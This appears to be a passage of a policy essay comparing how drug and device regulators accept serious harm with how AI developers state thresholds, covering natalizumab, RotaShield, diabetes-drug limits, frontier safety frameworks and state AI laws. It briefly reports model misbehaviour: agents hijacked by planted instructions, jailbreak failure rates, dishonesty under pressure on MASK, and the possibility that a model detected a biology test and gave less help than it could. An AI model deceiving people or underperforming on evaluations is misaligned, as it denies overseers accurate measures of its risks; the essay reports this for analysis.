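Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, also found that people demand very high safety before they will use self-driving cars. They attribute this partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. The second reason is sound for people who are in fact good drivers. A driver who crashes a quarter as often as the average human in the IIHS study would have about one crash per million miles, fewer than Waymo's 1.28. But many people who think they are that good are wrong, and even a very good driver is at risk from other drivers.

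### Choosing a baseline

Marginal risk depends as much on the baseline as on the system. The table compares Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 1.56 crashes per million miles, with four possible baselines, the last of which is invented.

| Baseline | Crashes per million miles | Waymo in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers in Phoenix | 4.63 | 66% lower |
| Human drivers in San Francisco | 2.40 | 35% lower |
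| Waymo in Phoenix | 1.10 | 42% higher |
| A careful driver in San Francisco | 0.60 | 160% higher |

The second row is the fairest estimate of what happens when a Waymo replaces an average local driver. The third is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the cars could do better, though streets differ between the two cities. The fourth addresses the complaint in Streetsblog USA's headline that the human average is too easy to beat. That average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe".

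Even if robotaxis are safer per mile, that does not guarantee fewer crashes either. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could reduce or reverse their benefit by adding traffic. At the rates in their study, total crashes would rise if every mile that people stopped driving led to more than about 3.2 robotaxi miles. Robotaxis drive some miles empty, and cheap rides could attract people who would otherwise have walked or taken a train.

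A baseline can also rise over time if a developer compares each new model with its last one, as Ziosi and colleagues found that some do. Suppose the health chatbot's developer allows each new version to cause up to 10% more deaths than the last. The first version causes 10 deaths a year and the second causes 11, so the marginal risk is one death a year. If deaths rise by 10% with every later version, the ninth will cause more than 21 a year. Each time, the developer could truthfully say that the new version was only slightly more dangerous than the last.

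Competition can have the same effect without any one company lowering its standards much. If each company allows itself to be slightly more dangerous than its most dangerous rival, the whole market becomes more dangerous even though each company's marginal risk stays small.

Fixing the baseline at one date would prevent this drift. Aviation in effect did this by keeping the figures from the 1960s. But a fixed baseline can be too lenient from the start, or become so as safer designs appear. If the health chatbot's developer always compared it with having no chatbot, the deaths it caused could rise from 10 a year to 39, and the developer could still say that the chatbot saved more people than it killed.

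## How drug and device regulators accept serious harm

Drug regulators compare a new medicine with the treatments patients already have, without setting a fixed baseline or limit. A risk they accept one year may therefore be too high the next, once a safer treatment reaches the market. The FDA approves medicines that it knows will kill some patients, although the Delaney Clause stops it from approving food additives that cause cancer.

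FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that, because every drug can have adverse effects, a company shows that its drug is safe by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks. The agency decides case by case, considering how severe the disease is, how well other treatments work, how uncertain the evidence is and whether doctors can manage the risk. It is likely to tolerate less risk from a preventive medicine, because the people who take it may be healthy.

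This method sets no general limit on deaths. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, says that the FDA uses specific thresholds to cap the rate of adverse events. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's own account, although the FDA did something similar for diabetes drugs between 2008 and 2020.

The FDA judges a drug by its effects on the whole group of patients who would take it. It may therefore refuse a drug that some patients would accept the risk of taking, especially if the benefit is modest and nobody can predict whom the drug will harm. If doctors can identify the patients who benefit most, the agency can approve the drug for them alone. For opioids, it also counts harm to people who were never meant to take the drug. A regulator that treated the health chatbot this way could allow it for adults but not for minors, and would count deaths it caused among people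 who never used it, such as pedestrians.

### A fatal infection in 1 in 1,000 patients

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of data. Robert Temple (2014), a senior FDA official, explains in *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* that it looked so promising because it cut the yearly relapse rate by about 68% compared with a placebo, a much larger effect than the only two alternatives had.

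In February 2005 the FDA learned that two patients treated with natalizumab had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that usually kills or severely disables people. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, stopped selling the drug and searched its trial records, where it found a third case in a patient who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. Two of the three patients died, according to Jones and Katz in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*.

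Three cases among about 3,000 patients is 1 in 1,000, but with so few cases the true rate could have been from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 340. Two of the three patients had multiple sclerosis. Both had taken the drug for more than two years, and few others had taken it that long, so the rate might have risen as more patients reached that point.

Even if we count only the two deaths and spread them over roughly two years of treatment, the yearly risk was about three times the 1 in 10,000 that Britain treats as the upper limit for people living near a nuclear site. But the patients stood to gain a great deal from natalizumab, while people living near a nuclear site gain little from it. Patients who knew that the drug could kill them gave what Temple calls "powerful personal testimony" for its return when the FDA consulted its advisory committee in March 2006. The committee voted unanimously to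 bring it back.

The drug returned to the market in June 2006 under conditions that FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* sets out. Doctors could prescribe it only for relapsing forms of the disease, generally after another treatment had failed, and not alongside other drugs that affect the immune system. Prescribers, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to register. Doctors had to examine patients three and six months after the first infusion and every six months after that.

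Before each infusion, staff also go through a checklist with the patient. Jones and Katz explain that if any answer is a warning sign, staff must withhold the drug until the prescriber specifically permits the infusion. If the centre does not return the checklist, the company normally stops sending the drug for that patient.

The FDA thus controlled how doctors used natalizumab instead of announcing how many infections it would accept. Registration also let it compare the number of infections with the number of patients. By September 2013 there had been 401 cases, and doctors could tell patients much more about their own risk. Temple gives these figures for patients whose blood shows exposure to the virus.

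| Time on natalizumab | PML cases per 1,000, no earlier immunosuppressants | PML cases per 1,000, earlier immunosuppressants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 months | Below 1 | 1 |
| 25 to 48 months | 3 | 13 |
| 49 to 72 months | 7 | 9 |

The original estimate of 1 in 1,000 would have badly misled a patient in her third year of treatment who had once taken immunosuppressants. By 2014 there were also three fairly well-tolerated pills for multiple sclerosis, so Temple expected that fewer people would need to accept the risk of natalizumab.

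It is less clear how many infections the programme prevented, and Jones and Katz end their summary of it by asking, "Does it really help?" There was no known treatment for PML, so finding a case early did not mean doctors could cure it.

### A bowel obstruction in 1 in 10,000 infants

RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children, went on sale in August 1998. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended its recommendation of the vaccine in July 1999 after reports that 15 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked (CDC, *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*). The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

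According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the vaccine caused one or two extra bowel obstructions for every 10,000 infants. Natalizumab returned to the market and RotaShield did not, even though the obstructions were far less deadly than the brain infections in the natalizumab trials and occurred at most a fifth as often. Almost all patients with this kind of obstruction recover fully with prompt treatment.

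The difference arose mostly because the infants were healthy, would normally have been at low risk of an obstruction, and had an alternative to the vaccine. Doctors believed that giving fluids by mouth could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. The same reasoning might have favoured the vaccine in a country where sick children could not get those fluids in time.

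A user's yearly risk of death from the health chatbot is 1 in 2 million, which is 200 to 400 times lower than the risk of obstruction from RotaShield. By this reasoning, the lower risk would not be enough to show that the chatbot was acceptable. If a free nurse phone line would have sent the same 40 people to hospital without causing any deaths, the chatbot's users would be taking the risk for very little benefit.

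RotaShield also shows how hard it is to find a rare harm before release. In 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had an obstruction, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. That difference could easily have been due to chance. At the rate CDC later estimated, a trial of 10,000 vaccinated infants would produce only one or two extra cases. The maker of a later vaccine, RotaTeq, tested it in a trial of 71,725 infants (American Family Physician, 2007), and CDC found no statistically significant risk of obstruction in the six weeks after vaccination.

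### The 1.8 and 1.3 limits for diabetes drugs

The FDA came closest to publishing a maximum acceptable risk in its December 2008 guidance on drugs for type 2 diabetes. Companies had been winning approval by showing that their drugs lowered blood sugar. But heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, and a drug could lower blood sugar and still cause heart attacks.

A scare over rosiglitazone, an approved diabetes drug, led to the guidance. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague pooled 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. Turner (2020) points out in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* that the data were compatible with an increase from 3% to 98%. Turner had told the FDA's advisers in 2007 that the study was too poor to deserve any weight. They voted 22 to 1 to keep rosiglitazone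 on the market, and the agency then raised the standard of evidence for new drugs.

The guidance, much of which FDA (2018) reproduces, asked companies to compare cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, in patients who took the drug and in a control group. The risk ratio is the rate of events in the drug group divided by the rate in the control group, so a ratio of 1.3 means a 30% higher rate with the drug. Because chance affects the results of any trial, statisticians put a 95% confidence interval around the ratio. The upper bound is roughly the highest true ratio consistent with the results.

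Before approval, a company had to show that the upper bound was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The table applies these limits to four invented trials, each with 5,000 patients on the drug and 5,000 on a placebo.

| Events, drug | Events, placebo | Risk ratio | Upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
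| 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.86 | Fails the first limit |
| 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 1.43 | Meets the first limit, needs another trial |
| 300 | 300 | 1.0 | 1.17 | Meets both limits |
| 330 | 300 | 1.1 | 1.28 | Meets both limits |

In the first three trials, patients on the drug did exactly as well as patients not taking it. The first trial failed only because 40 events were too few to exclude an 80% increase in risk. If the FDA had looked only at the ratio itself, a company could have passed by failing to find harm.

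The fourth drug passes even though the best estimate is that it causes 10% more events. The limit therefore allowed some extra harm, but usually less than 30%, because a drug that truly raised the risk by 30% would almost always fail. The FDA also considered the estimated ratio itself, and said that a ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound were below 1.8. Meeting the limits did not guarantee approval, since the drug's overall benefits still had to outweigh its risks.

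Companies had to enrol sicker patients and follow them for longer to collect enough cardiovascular events. The original trials of three diabetes drugs that the FDA was reviewing around 2008 recorded 40, 38 and 18 events. The later trials of the same drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621.

### What the trials cost and why the rule ended

This testing was expensive. Healio's *FDA committee debates merit of CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018) quotes one expert who counted 26 trials with more than 190,000 patients, and another who said a large trial could cost over $500 million.

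At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, preventing about 35 deaths is worth $500 million. Suppose a million people would take a new drug, and 1% of them would die of cardiovascular disease each year without it. A drug that raised this risk by 30% would kill 3,000 of them a year. A $500 million trial would be worth its cost if it had more than about a 1 in 85 chance of identifying such a drug a year before doctors would otherwise have noticed the harm.

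By 2018 eight drugs had completed trials under the guidance. None had increased the overall risk of cardiovascular events, and some had reduced it. Empagliflozin won FDA approval in 2016 for preventing cardiovascular deaths, a use no company had sought for a diabetes drug before the trials began. The trials also found harms that the limits did not cover. More patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, and more patients on canagliflozin had amputations, though experts disputed whether drugs of its type caused them. In Evidence-Based Diabetes Management's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018), Nissen, who had recommended the two-step process, said he had expected large trials to teach doctors "things you didn't otherwise know".

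Others thought it wasteful to keep testing every drug for a danger that no trial had found. In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk when nothing in a drug's development suggested one. They voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) records that most of them nevertheless wanted to replace the two limits, and many preferred a single limit before approval, such as 1.5.

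The agency went further in March 2020 and withdrew the guidance. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft replacement, cites the lack of any increased risk in the trials and advisers' objections to a "one-size-fits-all approach". The draft replaces the maximum risk ratio with a minimum amount of testing. For example, companies should have at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a drug in late-stage trials and should include at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have kidney or cardiovascular disease. Turner notes that the FDA had already removed the last of its special restrictions on rosiglitazone, the drug behind the original scare, in 2015.

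A developer could not simply apply the 1.3 limit to all deaths among its chatbot's users. If 0.5% of the health chatbot's 20 million users die each year, that is 100,000 deaths, and a ratio of 1.3 would mean 30,000 more, so a chatbot that killed thousands of people could pass. The limit worked for diabetes drugs because heart attacks and strokes were the specific danger doctors feared and were common enough among the patients to measure. A chatbot's developer would likewise have to choose a narrow outcome, such as deaths from overdoses among people who had asked about their medicines.

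### Devices and the maker's own criteria

Medical device makers often have to decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires each maker to write down its own criteria, based on the likelihood and severity of harm, and to compare its device with them. The standard does not set an acceptable rate of death or injury.

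If a risk is too high, the device maker must first try to design it out, then add protection such as an alarm, and rely on warnings only after that. When reducing the risk further is impracticable, the maker can still justify the remaining risk by showing that the medical benefits outweigh it. The maker must also judge all the remaining risks together and tell users about the significant ones.

The health chatbot's developer might first stop the model from calculating drug doses, then have a second model check its answers, and finally warn users to confirm advice with a pharmacist. The developer would then have to justify any of the ten deaths that remained. A lax company could choose lenient criteria and meet them easily, but device makers have less freedom to do this because a regulator or an outside auditor may examine their reasoning before the device goes on sale.

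When a randomised trial is impractical, a device company may treat a single group of patients and compare the result with a performance goal, a number that it agrees with the regulator beforehand and that everybody can check. Suppose the goal is that fewer than 5% of patients have a serious complication within a month. If 10 of 400 patients have one, the rate is 2.5% and the upper confidence bound is about 4.5%, so the device passes. If 5 of 200 do, the rate is the same, but the device fails because the bound is about 5.7%, which is above the 5% limit.

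### Software that prescribes and software that talks

A state could apply a cautious version of medical licensing to AI. For example, it could let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit and loosen oversight in stages. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they were made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

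Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If none of them came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. That rate would be alarming for a powerful drug but would matter much less if the AI could choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Such a list would probably do more to prevent deaths than the reviews.

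The FDA has moved slowly on chatbots for mental health. When its digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the agency had authorised none. Whether it regulates software as a medical device depends largely on what the maker intends the software for. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs to deal with the FDA, while one that sells a general assistant may not, even if far more depressed people confide in the assistant.

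### Applying medical rules to a general chatbot

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for the uses on its label. A general chatbot has no label listing its uses, and the same person may ask it for a poem and for advice about her mother's heart pills. Its developer could still judge each kind of use separately, and could not fairly offset deaths from medical advice with the benefits of writing poems. If recognising strokes accounted for most of the lives the health chatbot saved, and advice about medicines for most of the deaths it caused, the developer could keep the first use and withdraw the second, much as the FDA approves a drug for some patients only.

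Developers could run larger trials than drug companies do by giving a new safeguard to a random half of their users. But they seldom learn what happens to a user after a conversation, whereas in the diabetes trials researchers followed patients for years and independent experts checked each suspected heart attack. To rule out that a chatbot causes the deaths of more than 1 in 2 million users a year, its developer would have to follow 6 million users for a year and find that the chatbot had caused none of their deaths.

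Evidence about a chatbot's safety would also go out of date quickly, because its developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. Natalizumab was the same drug in 2013 as in 2006, so seven years of records could show who was most at risk. In 2018, most of the FDA's advisers did not want to assume that even closely related diabetes drugs were equally safe, since nobody knew exactly how the drugs affected the heart. Developers have at least as much reason to doubt that a new model is as safe as the last.

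Prescribers are harder to replace. The natalizumab checklist protects patients because a person can refuse to give the infusion, and patients can't get the drug elsewhere. A chatbot could ask about new symptoms before giving advice, but a user who dislikes the questions can lie or switch to a rival. Developers could copy labels much more easily, by showing users the measured death rate, just as natalizumab patients receive a written guide to the risks before every infusion.

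The largest difference between drug companies and AI developers is that a drug company needs permission to sell its product. Biogen Idec voluntarily stopped selling natalizumab, but it had to persuade the FDA before it could start again. Behrens and Özcan observe that AI developers mostly govern themselves through voluntary commitments, with no compulsory and continuous outside oversight. A developer that suspends its chatbot's health advice after a death can usually restore it without a regulator's permission.

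## What AI developers now say about tolerable harm

AI developers publish many numbers about harm, but hardly any of them is a stated tolerance, such as the number of deaths a company would accept. When developers write about catastrophes, they mostly describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. For everyday harm, they report how many users are in distress or how often a model misbehaved in a test.

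### The promise made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Read literally, this calls for a risk threshold, which states a probability and a severity of harm. Most companies that published policies set capability thresholds instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that nine of them contain capability thresholds. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six other companies that had made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no policy.

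Capability thresholds are practical because a company can test before release whether a model can break into a network, but not how many criminals will use it to do so. But these thresholds don't specify how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. The health chatbot's maker could similarly promise extra checks as soon as its model matched doctors on medical exams, without stating how many user deaths it would accept.

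### Three companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI does not put a figure on the probability of such harm. The framework has two thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented ones.

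The thresholds do affect what the company does. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, and concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20% and reported that the company was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

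OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger. The FDA used a similar test for diabetes drugs, which failed if the trial could not rule out an 80% increase in risk. But the FDA's limit applied to patient harm, while OpenAI's threshold applies to what Astra can do. OpenAI has not said what chance of a catastrophic attack it would accept after adding the safeguards.

Google DeepMind comes closer to a risk threshold. Its September 2025 framework applies to models that help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines probability and severity, so this would be a risk threshold if the company specified an amount. One reader might take "severe" to mean 50 deaths a year and another 50,000. The company declines to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, because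 it regards its misalignment thresholds as exploratory.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised safeguards that would bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, although it never put a number on "acceptable". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now recommends standards for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

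Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a risk report, published every three to six months, in which it must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. This resembles the FDA's case-by-case approach to drugs, except that Anthropic's chief executive and another officer make the decision. If they rely heavily on marginal risk, the company's board and an oversight trust must also approve.

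Some of Anthropic's capability thresholds contain numbers. The company would regard AI research as automated if, among other things, AI progress ran at double its normal pace. This threshold is measurable, but it does not limit how much harm the faster progress may cause.

### When the thresholds don't match

Each company writes its own thresholds, so similar models can trigger different rules. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a new model that could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High and introduced the safeguards that its framework required. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company had not committed in advance to any particular precautions for the more capable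 model, though it was free to take them.

A company's wording can also turn out to cover more than it intended. In April 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make new biological or chemical weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, the company said that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, but that a literal reading did not match the risks it was worried about. By July the threshold covered models that could replace the scarce specialists such a project would otherwise need to recruit. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but neither version includes a probability, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic now accepts more risk, less, or the same.

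### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, who mostly work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention of the subject, to 100%. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

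One criterion was whether a company expresses the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity, such as no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing over 100 deaths. No company scored more than 10%, the score for barely acknowledging a subject. OpenAI and Magic, a smaller developer, received 10% for putting figures on severe harm, and Meta received it for saying it hoped its framework would encourage research into quantifying risks. The companies also scored almost nothing for consulting outsiders or the public about how much risk to accept.

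The companies did better at describing what they want to avoid. Meta scored 75% for listing catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 50% for naming a level of harm: more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But it did not say what probability of such an event it would consider unacceptable.

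These scores measure only documents, and a company's conduct may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests, despite having committed to share such results. The researchers also chose a demanding benchmark, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods, and they assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. These limitations don't weaken the finding about probability and severity, which anyone can check by looking for a number in the frameworks.

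### xAI's two limits

The same assessment gave no company more than 10% for setting measurable limits on how often its safeguards may fail. That seems harsh on xAI, which had published one. xAI (2025) issued its first final framework in August 2025, and xAI (2025) kept two numerical limits when it revised the framework that December. It called them "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a model:

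- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- The model must be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

Both are limits in the sense used for the health chatbot, because a model that exceeds them should not go on sale. But they limit outputs, and nobody knows how many deaths would follow from a model that barely met them. If each restricted question had an independent 5% chance of being answered, someone who asked 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that answer brought them any closer to a weapon would depend on the question. A model could pass a 200-question test even if it answered the nine most dangerous questions.

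The MASK limit is looser still and would allow the release of a model that lied in 49% of the tests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the limits "near-meaningless" and says that meeting them provides little evidence of safety. It also reports that xAI said the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, did not raise serious concerns because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The published limit had no exception for coding models.

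At the end of June, xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that contains no numerical limit on harm or on bad answers. The company now says it will proceed only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", after considering their probability and scale and adding a safety margin. It may still apply the old limits internally, but outsiders can no longer use them to check a new model.

### Converting words into expected harm

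*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) proposes a way to compare these differently worded thresholds by converting them into a common unit, the harm they would allow each year. For each type of attack, the calculation is

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of one type each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. The researchers add up this extra harm across all types of attack and then adjust it for who can use the model. If restricting this model to vetted customers cut criminals' effective access to a tenth, the extra harm would fall to $20 million.

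They applied the method to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, they calculated that selling access to the general public would add about $68 billion. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, a figure taken from California's legal definition of a catastrophe, a company would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have.

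The exact amounts are very uncertain. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers based many of the other inputs on their own judgement. They also left out how AI helps defenders. Almost three-quarters of the extra harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, where defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented 75% of that harm, the total would fall to about $31 billion. That is still far above $1 billion, so the conclusion about public access is more reliable than the estimate it is based on.

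A harder problem is that the $1 billion in the Californian law describes the damage from a single incident, while the researchers use it as a rough benchmark for a whole year of mostly small ones. No legislature or company has said that $1 billion a year is acceptable. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths, so the health chatbot could kill seven times as many people as it does and still be roughly at the benchmark. The method can show what a threshold implies, but somebody still has to decide how much harm to accept.

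### Why biological weapons have no number

The researchers could not fill in the formula for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the death toll of a successful one is hypothetical. Later crime figures can correct a wrong estimate of cybercrime, but no such figures exist for engineered pandemics, so experts cannot check their estimates, however carefully they state their uncertainty.

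The researchers divided an attack into stages, from planning to release, and multiplied the chances of completing each one. If an AI model raises the chance of completing the planning stage from 50% to 100%, the chance of the whole attack doubles. But if another stage has only a 1% chance of success, the whole attack still can't have more than a 1% chance. AI has so far helped most with the stages that depend on information. The main obstacles are in stages that require materials and practical skill, and the researchers warn that laboratory automation and other tools are reducing those obstacles. An attacker may also have several ways to get past a stage, which makes the sequence less restrictive than it looks.

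Direct experiments have not settled how much AI helps. Anthropic compared people's scores on planning tasks with and without its models, and had said in advance that a doubling would be a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be chance. Opus 4.6 might also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

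The researchers therefore describe what a limit would need to contain but refuse to set one. Their reason for not setting one is better than those most companies give, but it applies much less to cyberattacks, and hardly at all to a chatbot that gives health advice to 20 million people.

### What companies say about everyday harm

The frameworks don't cover the health chatbot's ten deaths. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at harm to thousands of people, and Anthropic reserves its policy for dangers such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. A chatbot could cause hundreds of separate deaths a year without meeting either standard.

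OpenAI published the best-known figures on everyday harm in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. The first group was 1.2 million people at the time. If the shares were the same in September 2026, the two groups would be 1.8 million and 840,000 people.

These measured rates describe the state that users are in, not harm that ChatGPT causes. If the chatbot's replies led 1 in 100,000 of those 1.2 million people each week to a suicide that would not otherwise have happened, that would be 12 deaths a week, or more than 600 a year. OpenAI's 0.15% would be the same if the replies instead saved that many people. The company deserves credit for publishing figures that were bound to make alarming headlines, but the figures are not evidence about whether its product is safe, and they don't include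 a limit on how many deaths would be acceptable.

Companies' reports on new models include a different kind of measured rate, the share of tests in which the model misbehaved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) gives these results. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The range in the second row covers two versions of the model.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
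|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in chat | The model complies | 0.00 |
| The same, with a user's jailbreak | The model complies | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| AgentHarm | The model carries out a harmful task as an agent | 0.30 |
| AgentDojo | An attacker hijacks the model with planted instructions | 0.33 |

Even in the first row, the model may sometimes comply, because xAI rounds to two decimal places and 0.00 could mean any rate below 0.5%. A million harmful requests could therefore produce up to 5,000 harmful answers. xAI says it will keep exploring further safeguards for agents, such as real-time monitoring, but it does not say what failure rate would be low enough.

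Anthropic comes closer to discussing tolerance in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one in a thousand, or one in a million, of those people could use the answer to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because those people could do little damage or the answer is so useful to everyone else.

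Suppose a million people ask the health chatbot for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. A hundred of them want to hurt themselves, and the answer contributes to one death but prevents four accidental overdoses. By this reasoning the chatbot should probably answer, and its developer would be accepting the death. Anthropic thus openly accepts that the best policy will sometimes help people who mean harm. But the "one in a million" is the share of people who might misuse an answer to a very dangerous question, and readers could easily mistake it for a rate of death that Anthropic considers acceptable.

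### What the law requires companies to state

Governments have begun to require statements about acceptable risk, though not numerical ones. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk for each major danger, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risks to be acceptable. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm. But the code lets each company decide what is acceptable, and the public may see less of a company's framework than the EU's AI Office, which receives it in full. xAI's framework of June 2026 follows the code's language closely and addresses each of these points without publishing a limit.

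California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures for deaths and damage.

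California's figure of 50 deaths only determines which risks a developer has to address. It is not a legal tolerance for up to 50 deaths, and neither state specifies how probable such an incident may be. A thousand separate deaths from bad medical advice would fall outside the definition.

The laws have this gap partly because legislators built on what companies were already doing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but not for failing to meet a common standard, because none exists. Stelling and colleagues add that what would count as a violation remains unclear. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own commitments, they have a reason to keep them vague. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" would be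 much harder to enforce than a promise that a model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, which a prosecutor could check by testing the model and counting the answers.

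## The argument that a stated rate makes developers answerable

The main attraction of a public number is that other people can hold a company to it. Someone who wants developers to publish an acceptable rate of serious harm could argue as follows:

1. Any widely used AI system causes some serious harm.
2. A developer that deploys such a system has already accepted some rate of harm.
3. Nobody can challenge a rate that the developer has not stated.
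4. Outsiders can check a stated rate against what happens.
5. A developer that others can challenge and check takes more care.

Few people would deny that a chatbot answering a billion health questions a year will sometimes contribute to a death. The other four claims are easier to dispute, especially that outsiders can check the rate.

### Accepting a risk and accepting a rate

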